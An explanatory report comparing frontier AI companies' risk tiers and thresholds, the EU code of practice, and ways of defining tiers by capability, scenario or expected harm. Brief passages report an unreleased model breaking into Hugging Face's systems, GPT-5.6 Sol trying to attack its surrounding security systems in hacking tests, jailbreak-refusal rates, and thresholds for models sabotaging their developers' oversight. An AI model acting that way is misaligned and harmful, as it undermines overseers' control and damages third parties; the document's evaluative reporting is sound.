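# Standardising AI risk tiers: aggregation, comparability, scientific grounding and room for innovation

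## What is a risk tier, and what would a shared standard add?

A risk tier is a predefined category of risk, together with the safeguards that an AI model in that category must have. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, use tiers to decide how closely to guard a model, whether to release it, and to whom. They set out their tiers in safety frameworks, which are published policies for testing their most advanced models and responding to severe risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

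Each company has written its own risk tiers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares frameworks from twelve companies. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities High or Critical, the chipmaker NVIDIA scores models from one to five, and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, has four levels. Nobody can tell from the labels whether a four at NVIDIA is more or less alarming than a four at G42. A shared standard would have to make these levels comparable, and it is not yet clear how far the science can support that.

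### From capability to residual risk

An AI model might be able to find a security hole in an organisation's computer network and write code to exploit it. That skill is a capability, something the model can do whether or not anyone misuses it. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. In this example, the hazard might be a criminal gang using the model to attack a hospital. The harm is what the hospital and its patients then suffer, such as cancelled operations, stolen records or a ransom. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

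One way to combine them is expected harm: multiply the probability of each harmful outcome by its size, and add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing the model creates a 20% chance each year of an attack costing $10 million and a 1% chance of one costing $1 billion. The expected harm is then

(0.20 × $10 million) + (0.01 × $1,000 million) = $12 million a year,

and the rare attack accounts for $10 million of it. Now the company adds a mitigation, meaning a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. It installs a filter that stops three out of four attacks of either size. The probabilities drop to 5% and 0.25%, and the expected harm to $3 million. That $3 million is the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations.

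The model's capability, which is what most AI tests measure, has not changed. A test can show that the model can break into a practice network, but not how many gangs want to attack hospitals or how quickly hospitals repair their software. If someone publishes a trick that defeats the filter, the risk goes back to $12 million overnight while the test score stays the same.

### How a tier works

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes tiering as a cycle in which the company assesses the model, classifies it, applies mitigations and then assesses it again.

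Assessment draws on tests of the model and, ideally, on knowledge of the attackers and defences it will face. The company then classifies the model by comparing the result with its thresholds. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as predefined points at which a potential risk warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. A tier is the range between two thresholds. As an illustration, the Oxford memo suggests that society might accept an 85% chance of minor harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance.

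Measurements can be wrong, so the memo adds a safety buffer below the threshold. If testers may have missed some of a model's hacking skill, a model that scores just under the threshold goes into the higher tier. The buffer should be larger when the measurement error is larger, and for higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm.

Mitigations can be chosen in two ways. The company can pick any mix of safeguards that brings the risk down to an acceptable level, which the memo calls a risk budget. For example, it might compare a $500,000 refusal technique that makes dangerous help 10% harder to extract (the memo's figures, which are arbitrary) with something cheaper. Alternatively, a regulator can prescribe the safeguards for each tier, regardless of cost. The memo suggests that prescription may make sense while the science of mitigation is young, such as for protecting a model's weights, the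 learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, from theft.

The company has to forecast the model's abilities from its computing power and data and assign a provisional tier before training begins, because a thief can steal the weights during training. It then tests the model at checkpoints during training, at the end of training, and again once the safeguards are in place. After release, the company should repeat the whole process if someone finds a new way around the filter or a new tool extends the model's skill.

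Europe now has a version of this cycle in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code through which providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, so that the next trigger is set in advance. They allow for a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the full assessment.

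The AI Act also has four better-known levels, which sort uses of AI rather than models. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* page lists social scoring as an "unacceptable" risk, recruitment as "high", chatbots as "limited" and spam filters as "minimal". The same model can be used in both a spam filter and a hiring tool. According to *Risk levels*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the four levels apply only to AI systems, and general-purpose models face separate requirements. A model's ability to break into networks therefore does not make it "high-risk" in the Act's sense. The recent delay to the high-risk rules also does not affect the tiers in safety frameworks. The amendment that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the rules for uses such as employment and credit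 assessment to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### How tiers came to AI

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company based these levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy covered only catastrophes, events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

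| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too weak or unreliable to add significant risk | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, a usage policy |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy | Security that should defeat non-state attackers, intensive attempts by experts to misuse the model before release |
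| ASL-4 | Undefined at first | To be settled before training any ASL-3 model |

Anthropic rated Claude 2, its model at the time, ASL-2 and promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards. It also noted that the biological analogy fails at the top of the scale, because the highest biosafety levels cover particular germs that exist today, while the upper ASLs describe systems that nobody had built. So it left ASL-4 undefined and promised only to define it on time. A more important difference for standardisation is that the US government sets the biosafety levels, while Anthropic set the ASLs for itself.

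Even a careful company has to make choices that another could reasonably make differently. Anthropic measured added danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' models from that baseline for fear of a race to the bottom. Its policy also used "ASL-3" mainly to name a set of safeguards, but acknowledged that people would call a model "ASL-3" if its abilities required those safeguards. A reader who sees a model's tier needs to know which meaning applies. A good filter would lower the tier of our hospital-hacking model if the tier describes residual risk, but not if it describes ability.

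Tiers and thresholds became an industry-wide undertaking at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Under the pledge, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and continues with a model only if it judges that the residual risk will stay below them. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, the company does not develop or deploy the model. Companies are to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", but they write the thresholds themselves and can base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting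 in which people use the model. This freedom more or less guaranteed that the frameworks would differ.

In the same announcement, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds "need to be interoperable". A day later, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Since then, most progress has come from companies, twelve of which published or updated frameworks in 2025. On the government side, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was still no established mechanism for checking, before a model is released, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

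### The Oxford memo and its four aims

The Oxford memo, dated 16 June 2025, came out of this situation. The Initiative had convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the groundwork for what Caputo and fourteen co-authors call a "gold standard" for risk tiers, meaning a model for wider standardisation and a focal point around which governments and companies can deliberate and coordinate. They write that a complete gold standard needs further work, and that the science is too immature to show which approach is best. The memo reports a discussion and includes no trial of any tier on a real model, so its recommendations are only informed opinion.

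The memo's diagnosis is harder to dismiss. Scholars tend to examine one company's procedures at a time, but society bears the combined risk from all companies. The memo calls for a standard that would allow aggregation and comparison, have a consistent scientific basis, and leave room for innovation. These four goals conflict with one another.

Aggregation means adding up the risks from different models and companies. Suppose three companies release models that can break into networks, and a health ministry wants to know the total danger to hospitals. It needs all three risks in a single unit, perhaps dollars of expected loss per year. If two of the companies have only an expert's feeling that the risk is "low", they would have to make up a dollar figure, and the ministry's total would lack scientific grounding.

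Comparability means that an outsider can tell whether two companies' tiers represent the same amount of danger. The easy way to achieve this is to have every company run the same test. But one company might have built a harder practice network, with defenders who fight back, that exposes skills the common test misses. A rule that counted only the common test would discourage that company from improving its own test.

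Scientific grounding requires evidence that justifies both a model's tier and the safeguards that go with it. The right evidence depends on circumstances such as who can access the model. Testers need to study the vetting process if only vetted security firms can use the model, but if anyone can download the weights, they need to know how much hacking skill a determined stranger could draw out with unlimited time. Two companies that release their models in these different ways may each gather the right evidence and still end up with ratings that nobody can compare.

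Room for innovation is the freedom to try better tests and safeguards. For example, a company might replace its filter with a monitor that tracks accounts for weeks and closes suspicious ones. This could work far better, but until someone measures how much better, the ministry has no number to put into its total.

### Words, measurements and limits

A shared standard could cover vocabulary, measurement or the acceptable level of risk. Companies and governments could agree on one of these without agreeing on the others, and treating them separately eases much of the tension.

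Vocabulary is the easiest part to standardise, because companies could agree on common terms without changing any test or safeguard, but even that work is unfinished. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop held with the UK AI Security Institute at the Paris summit, warns that the various types of threshold have no universally accepted definitions. The problem is worse for "systemic risk", which Bengio and colleagues use for the ways in which AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, while the AI Act uses it for risks specific to the most capable models.

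A measurement standard would set how testers arrive at a result, including which practice network and tools they use and how many attempts they allow. Two companies could then both report that their models broke in on four tries out of ten and know that their results were comparable, though one might still release its model while the other withheld its own.

At that point they disagree about the acceptable level of risk, which no test can settle. The workshop's participants asked "how safe is safe enough?" and acknowledged that any answer involves value judgements, which a precise-looking number can hide. In aviation, the US regulator holds that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted that AI could have a similar threshold, because the systems are new, keep changing,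 serve many purposes and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. That is a fair argument for starting the discussion now, but the accident data for AI is still missing.

The EU's code gives its signatories a common term, a common procedure and a requirement that tiers be measurable, but it does not set a common limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must do so beforehand and so cannot relax the criteria just before a release. Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should make this choice. For now, two signatories could test the same network-breaking model, get the same result, follow the code, and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

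## How do companies' risk thresholds differ today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. They worry about many of the same disasters, but a model can cross one company's threshold and fall short of another's. The companies also differ on what they must do once a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A High model significantly increases a danger that already exists, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger, and it needs safeguards during development too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting this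 April 2025 version by August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists thresholds in a table instead of relying on the AI Safety Levels of the first version. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could sabotage the organisations that depend on it, and one concerns automated research. For each threshold, the table gives Anthropic's own plans and its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if its competitors don't.

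Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes these as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI use some of the same labels to mean different things. Google DeepMind's "Critical" marks the point where severe harm becomes more likely, which is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical". Google DeepMind uses "Tracked" for a lower level of ability, whereas OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" are the three risks themselves.

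The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for three risks. "High-standard" refers to a set of requirements in OpenAI's framework, and "ASL-3 protections" are the safeguards that Anthropic kept from its old third level.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Ability that triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | | | | |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Helping them create known threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before release |
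| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None given | Helping them make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | None given | Enabling a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle alone | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
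| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Best AI models of 2023 | Replacing the rare specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit | ASL-3 protections for more uses; advice to policymakers on detection |
| **Cyberattacks** | | | | |
| OpenAI, High | Unspecified | None given | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | High-standard security; safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
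| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | None given | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack | Halt development, as above |
| Anthropic | No threshold | | | |
| **AI research** | | | | |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | Matching the effect of a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them | High-standard security |
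| OpenAI, Critical | The company | Pace of progress in 2024 | Superhuman research, or progress five times as fast for several months | Halt development, as above |
| Anthropic | The company | Pace of progress without much AI help | Replacing all research staff at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress | Security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, reports with outside review |

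### Biological weapons

For known weapons, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds cover help to nearly the same kind of person, someone with some scientific training but no special expertise. OpenAI refers to "meaningful" help and Anthropic to "significantly" helping, which probably mean the same thing, since neither company quantifies its term.

Companies' thresholds differ in how much of an attack a model must help with. Imagine a model that can guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but can't help with spreading it. OpenAI would presumably rate this model High, because it helps a novice create a biological threat. Anthropic's threshold requires the model to help people both obtain and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, so the same model might stay below it.

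Companies also differ in the baseline they use to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for known weapons. Anthropic uses 2023 for novel weapons and gives no date for known ones. Two teams with identical laboratory results could therefore report quite different uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 18% with the best AI model of 2023 and 25% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only 7 against the 2023 one.

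Both companies were right to fix a baseline date. If they compared each model with the previous year's, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model appearing to add much.

Companies also seem to set their thresholds around different sizes of disaster. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first policy had a similar definition, but its current policy describes catastrophic risk more loosely, citing existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but it is unclear whether it would be catastrophic under Anthropic's current policy.

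The companies are closer on the worst biological threats. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns agents that could kill millions. Anthropic describes the attacker in more detail, as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The model would replace a leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the programme would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI says only that the model enables "an expert". A model that helps a lone expert but can't replace the specialists a team lacks might therefore be Critical at OpenAI and below the threshold at Anthropic.

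### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI-research thresholds contain the most numbers, which makes them easier to compare. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, for several months, it produces each generation of progress in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks, which implies that it took 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace.

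If AI cut those 20 weeks to 8, progress would be 2.5 times as fast. That is too slow to meet OpenAI's measure but could be enough for Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't use 2024 as its baseline. It requires the new pace to be double both the pace it would have expected and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

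In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that "double" referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In the current policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a single year. Researchers who are twice as productive might fall well short of that, for instance if they have to wait for computing power.

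OpenAI's High threshold is much closer to a measure of productivity, since a model meets it by being as useful as giving every researcher a good assistant. It works as an early warning. From March 2025, Anthropic also had a lower, early-warning threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below this threshold, but admitted that confirming this was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of its policy, and the current table has only one AI-research threshold. Anthropic says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

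Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's ratings of the two models the company released in November 2026. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement, while Sol is below that level. Astra's High rating doesn't show whether it would cross Anthropic's threshold, because a model can be an excellent assistant to every researcher long before it doubles the pace of progress.

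### Risks that appear in different places

Category names can also hide similarities. All three companies worry about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this risk, covering AI with extensive access to sensitive assets and enough independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

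OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment. It lists long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among its Research Categories, risks it is still learning to measure. But if a model is High or Critical for any tracked risk, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. According to Flynn and colleagues, Google DeepMind deals with misalignment partly through its thresholds for AI research, since a company is likely to use a model that is good at AI research in its own development process. Comparing the companies by category name would wrongly suggest that only Anthropic takes misalignment seriously.

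The companies disagree more clearly about manipulation. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional expected harm on a severe scale. To apply it, testers need to know both how persuasive the model is and how much harm the persuasion would do. OpenAI doesn't include manipulation in either its tracked or its research categories. One reason may be its rule that a tracked risk must cause harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that works slowly over many conversations might not qualify.

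### Cyber risk in April 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber risk in February 2026. In March, it extended the safeguards for that level to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In April, it also rated GPT-5.5 High. The same month, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

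Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations that secure critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. OpenAI's framework allows the public release of a model rated High once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic therefore restricted the release of Mythos Preview more than OpenAI's framework requires for a High model.

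Anthropic has since made restrictions like this routine. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) describes public models that block most cybersecurity work, and three levels of access for security professionals who pass a check. Unlike risk tiers, which classify models, these "access tiers" classify customers. OpenAI similarly gives only approved defenders the full hacking abilities of its strongest models. The two companies' practices are much the same, although only OpenAI has a cyber threshold.

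The critics still have a point, because a published threshold for cyber risk would give outsiders something to hold Anthropic to. Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Without a threshold for cyber risk, it is equally free to lift a restriction in that area. A hospital's security team can see that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but it can't tell how skilled the next model would have to be for Anthropic to restrict that one too.

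### What a threshold commits a company to

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber risk. Under the strictest commitment in its framework, OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

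OpenAI paused any use of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already suspended some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), while smaller-scale training continued. These precautions were expensive, with monitoring alone adding about 20% to the computing cost of the activities it covered.

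The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers was to get access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

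OpenAI's framework requires a halt for a model that reaches the threshold, but it left the company a good deal of discretion. Through most of August, OpenAI's position was only that Astra might have reached the threshold, and by the time it made the rating official, it considered the safeguards ready. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides what they are. Still, the threshold clearly led to more caution, including delays and tighter security.

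Applying the threshold also takes judgement. A model is Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system. Together with strong benchmark results, this convinced OpenAI that Astra met the threshold, but another company might have wanted to see successful attacks on more systems before calling it "many".

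Astra also shows why a high tier does not necessarily mean a high residual risk. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model rated High, tried this in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra, which is rated Critical, behaved better than Sol in these tests, but it could do far more damage if its safeguards failed.

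A single tier can also cover a wide range of abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, from the flagship Sol to Luna, the cheapest, as High for both cyber and biological risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities, which suggests that it saw differences between them that the shared label doesn't show.

Before externally launching a model that has reached a relevant Critical level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For advanced AI-research abilities, it also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use. Anthropic likewise recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe, instead of following a fixed list of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes new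 safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.

So far the companies share only the format, not a common standard. Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that a severe, pervasive and undetected form is "very unlikely". To compare this with a Google DeepMind safety case, a reader would have to know whether Anthropic's "low" is below what Google DeepMind calls "manageable".

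### Wording, substance and choice

A shared glossary would clear up the two meanings of "Critical" and of "Tracked", and probably the difference between "meaningful" and "significant" help. It could also group the companies' thoughts on misalignment under one heading without changing any test.

Companies' thresholds differ in substance on baselines, the pace of AI research and whether a weapon must be deployed, so the same model can be above one company's threshold and below another's. Some of these differences may be accidents of drafting. There is no obvious reason for one company to compare with 2021 and another with 2023, and they could probably agree on a common year without losing anything important.

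Other differences look deliberate. The companies study one another's policies. OpenAI acknowledges that its framework draws partly on Meta's and that some of its reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the months after it restricted Mythos Preview and still did not add a cyber threshold, so the omission was probably deliberate. OpenAI's promise to halt development and Anthropic's preference for arguments over fixed requirements also reflect different views of how much a company can sensibly commit to in advance.

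Definitions can vary even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act, relies on legal thresholds for computing power that its *Preparedness Framework* does not use, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also deals with the definitions in California's AI law, SB 53, in documents separate from its main policy. A regulator who asks either company whether a model poses a catastrophic risk will first have to specify which definition it means.

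## Should tiers be defined by capability, scenario or expected harm?

Most thresholds in companies' safety frameworks describe what a model can do. A tier boundary could instead depend on how far a particular disaster has progressed, or on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Here are invented examples of each type for the model that can break into hospital networks. A capability boundary might be a 40% success rate on a practice network. A scenario boundary might be the ability to guide a gang through every step from choosing a hospital to locking its records. An expected-harm boundary might be $10 million a year in added losses to hospitals.

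### Capability

According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies mostly use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A tester can run the practice network without knowing anything about criminal gangs. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is even easier to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless.

But a capability test leaves out the attackers and the defences. If every hospital patched its software, our model would do far less damage but stay in the same tier.

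Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that thresholds for different abilities can also allow different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A company might hold back one model over a one-in-a-million chance of a biological disaster and release another with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an equally deadly cyberattack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that abilities that look tolerable separately may be dangerous together.

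Older safety standards, such as ISO/IEC Guide 51, start from the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows that approach and warns that some new AI safety practices may undermine established risk management.

### Scenarios

Caputo and colleagues suggest choosing a core set of representative disasters and defining tiers by how much of each has occurred. The full disaster would be the top tier, and partial harms would be lower tiers. Read literally, this would put a model in the top tier only after the disaster. Counting how many steps of the scenario the model can carry out in tests would be more useful.

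Meta's February 2025 framework works more like that, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it. Meta names outcomes it considers intolerable, describes scenarios that lead to them, and assesses whether a model could "uniquely enable" one. "Uniquely" is a demanding condition, because a model presumably would not meet it if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

Scenarios take account of the attacker and the target, outlast any particular test, and suit harms that nobody can quantify. But no list of scenarios for a general-purpose model will be complete, and a scenario does not include a probability. If a model can complete four of the six steps in a hospital attack, the last two might be trivial against a village clinic and nearly impossible against a national health service.

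### Expected harm

A risk threshold limits the harm itself. It can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can hold both to the same standard. Koessler and colleagues also argue that fixing the limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can still choose its safeguards, including ones devised after the limit was set.

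In 2024 they found that AI companies did not appear to have such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gives OpenAI's framework only 10% for stating its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. OpenAI quantifies how large a severe harm is, but not how likely it would have to be for the company to find it unacceptable.

A shared limit would have to specify what it covers and over what period. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. When the regulator combined them, it set the new limit at 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the old ones. If one AI company applied a limit to hospital attacks alone and another applied the same number to all cyberattacks, the second company would have a much stricter standard. Similarly, a limit on harm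 within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. This uncertainty also lets a company produce whatever estimate it needs. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, which makes it harder for any of them to steer the overall estimate.

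Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law has the same problem with causation in general, and that regulators can specify which harms count. Judging how many deaths are acceptable is awkward, but a company already does so implicitly each time it releases a model.

### Which basis should come first?

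Caputo and colleagues would use numbers wherever a risk can be modelled, scenarios where numbers are impossible, and capabilities only where scenarios are impossible too. They consider cyber risk a good candidate for numbers because the field has tested methods, victims report many attacks, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. The last step is harder to follow, because if nobody can describe how an ability would lead to harm, it is difficult to know which ability to test.

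Koessler and colleagues also think expected harm is the better principle, but for now they would rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. Suppose a government limits the added losses to hospitals to $10 million a year. Analysts estimate that a model with a 20% success rate on the practice network would add $3 million, one with 40% would add $9 million and one with 60% would add $25 million. The company sets its capability threshold at 40%, and its testers then only need to check the success rate. If hospitals improve their defences, the analysts redo the estimates and move the threshold, but the limit stays at $10 million.

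A company could also compare its risk estimate directly with the limit before a release. Because such estimates are still so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would not let this comparison alone decide whether the release goes ahead. Exceeding the limit might instead require the company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

The two positions are closer than they look, and Jonas Schuett co-wrote both. The Oxford memo is mainly about what a tier should mean, while Koessler and colleagues are mainly concerned with which measurement should trigger action. The EU's code combines the two approaches. It bases its tiers on capabilities, but according to CSET, providers also have to compare them with risk estimates.

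### Estimating risk in six steps

The weight these estimates deserve depends on how analysts produce them. Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, published one of the first systematic methods in December 2025. Three of them, Malcolm Murray, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also worked on the Oxford memo, so the memo's preference for quantities does not independently support the method. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

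The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyber attacks, this gave 560 combinations, which the researchers cut to nine by looking at past attacks, removing implausible ones and keeping cases where AI might make a difference. The attackers range from amateurs to the best-resourced state hackers.

Next, they break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate:

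expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage, because an attacker has to get into the network, move through it and then do the damage. If those chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the previous stage worked, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. If an attacker has alternative routes, the researchers calculate the chance that at least one works. For independent routes with chances of 30% and 40%, that is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%. Smaller stages are easier to estimate, but a very detailed model can leave out routes that an expert would consider in an overall judgement.

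The third step sets a baseline without AI, using incident reports, statistics and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

They then choose key risk indicators, measurable proxies for how much AI changes each quantity. They mostly want these to be standard tests, which are cheaper to repeat for each new model than experiments with human volunteers. The cyber study uses Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, and ranks the tasks by difficulty.

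In the fifth step, experts translate test results into risk. They estimate how likely a gang with full access to a model is to succeed at a given stage, based on the hardest task that the model can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. One ransomware scenario, an attack on a small business, required 50 such estimates from each expert in each round. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

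Because this is slow, the researchers used human experts for only that one scenario. For all nine scenarios, they had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different cybersecurity experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

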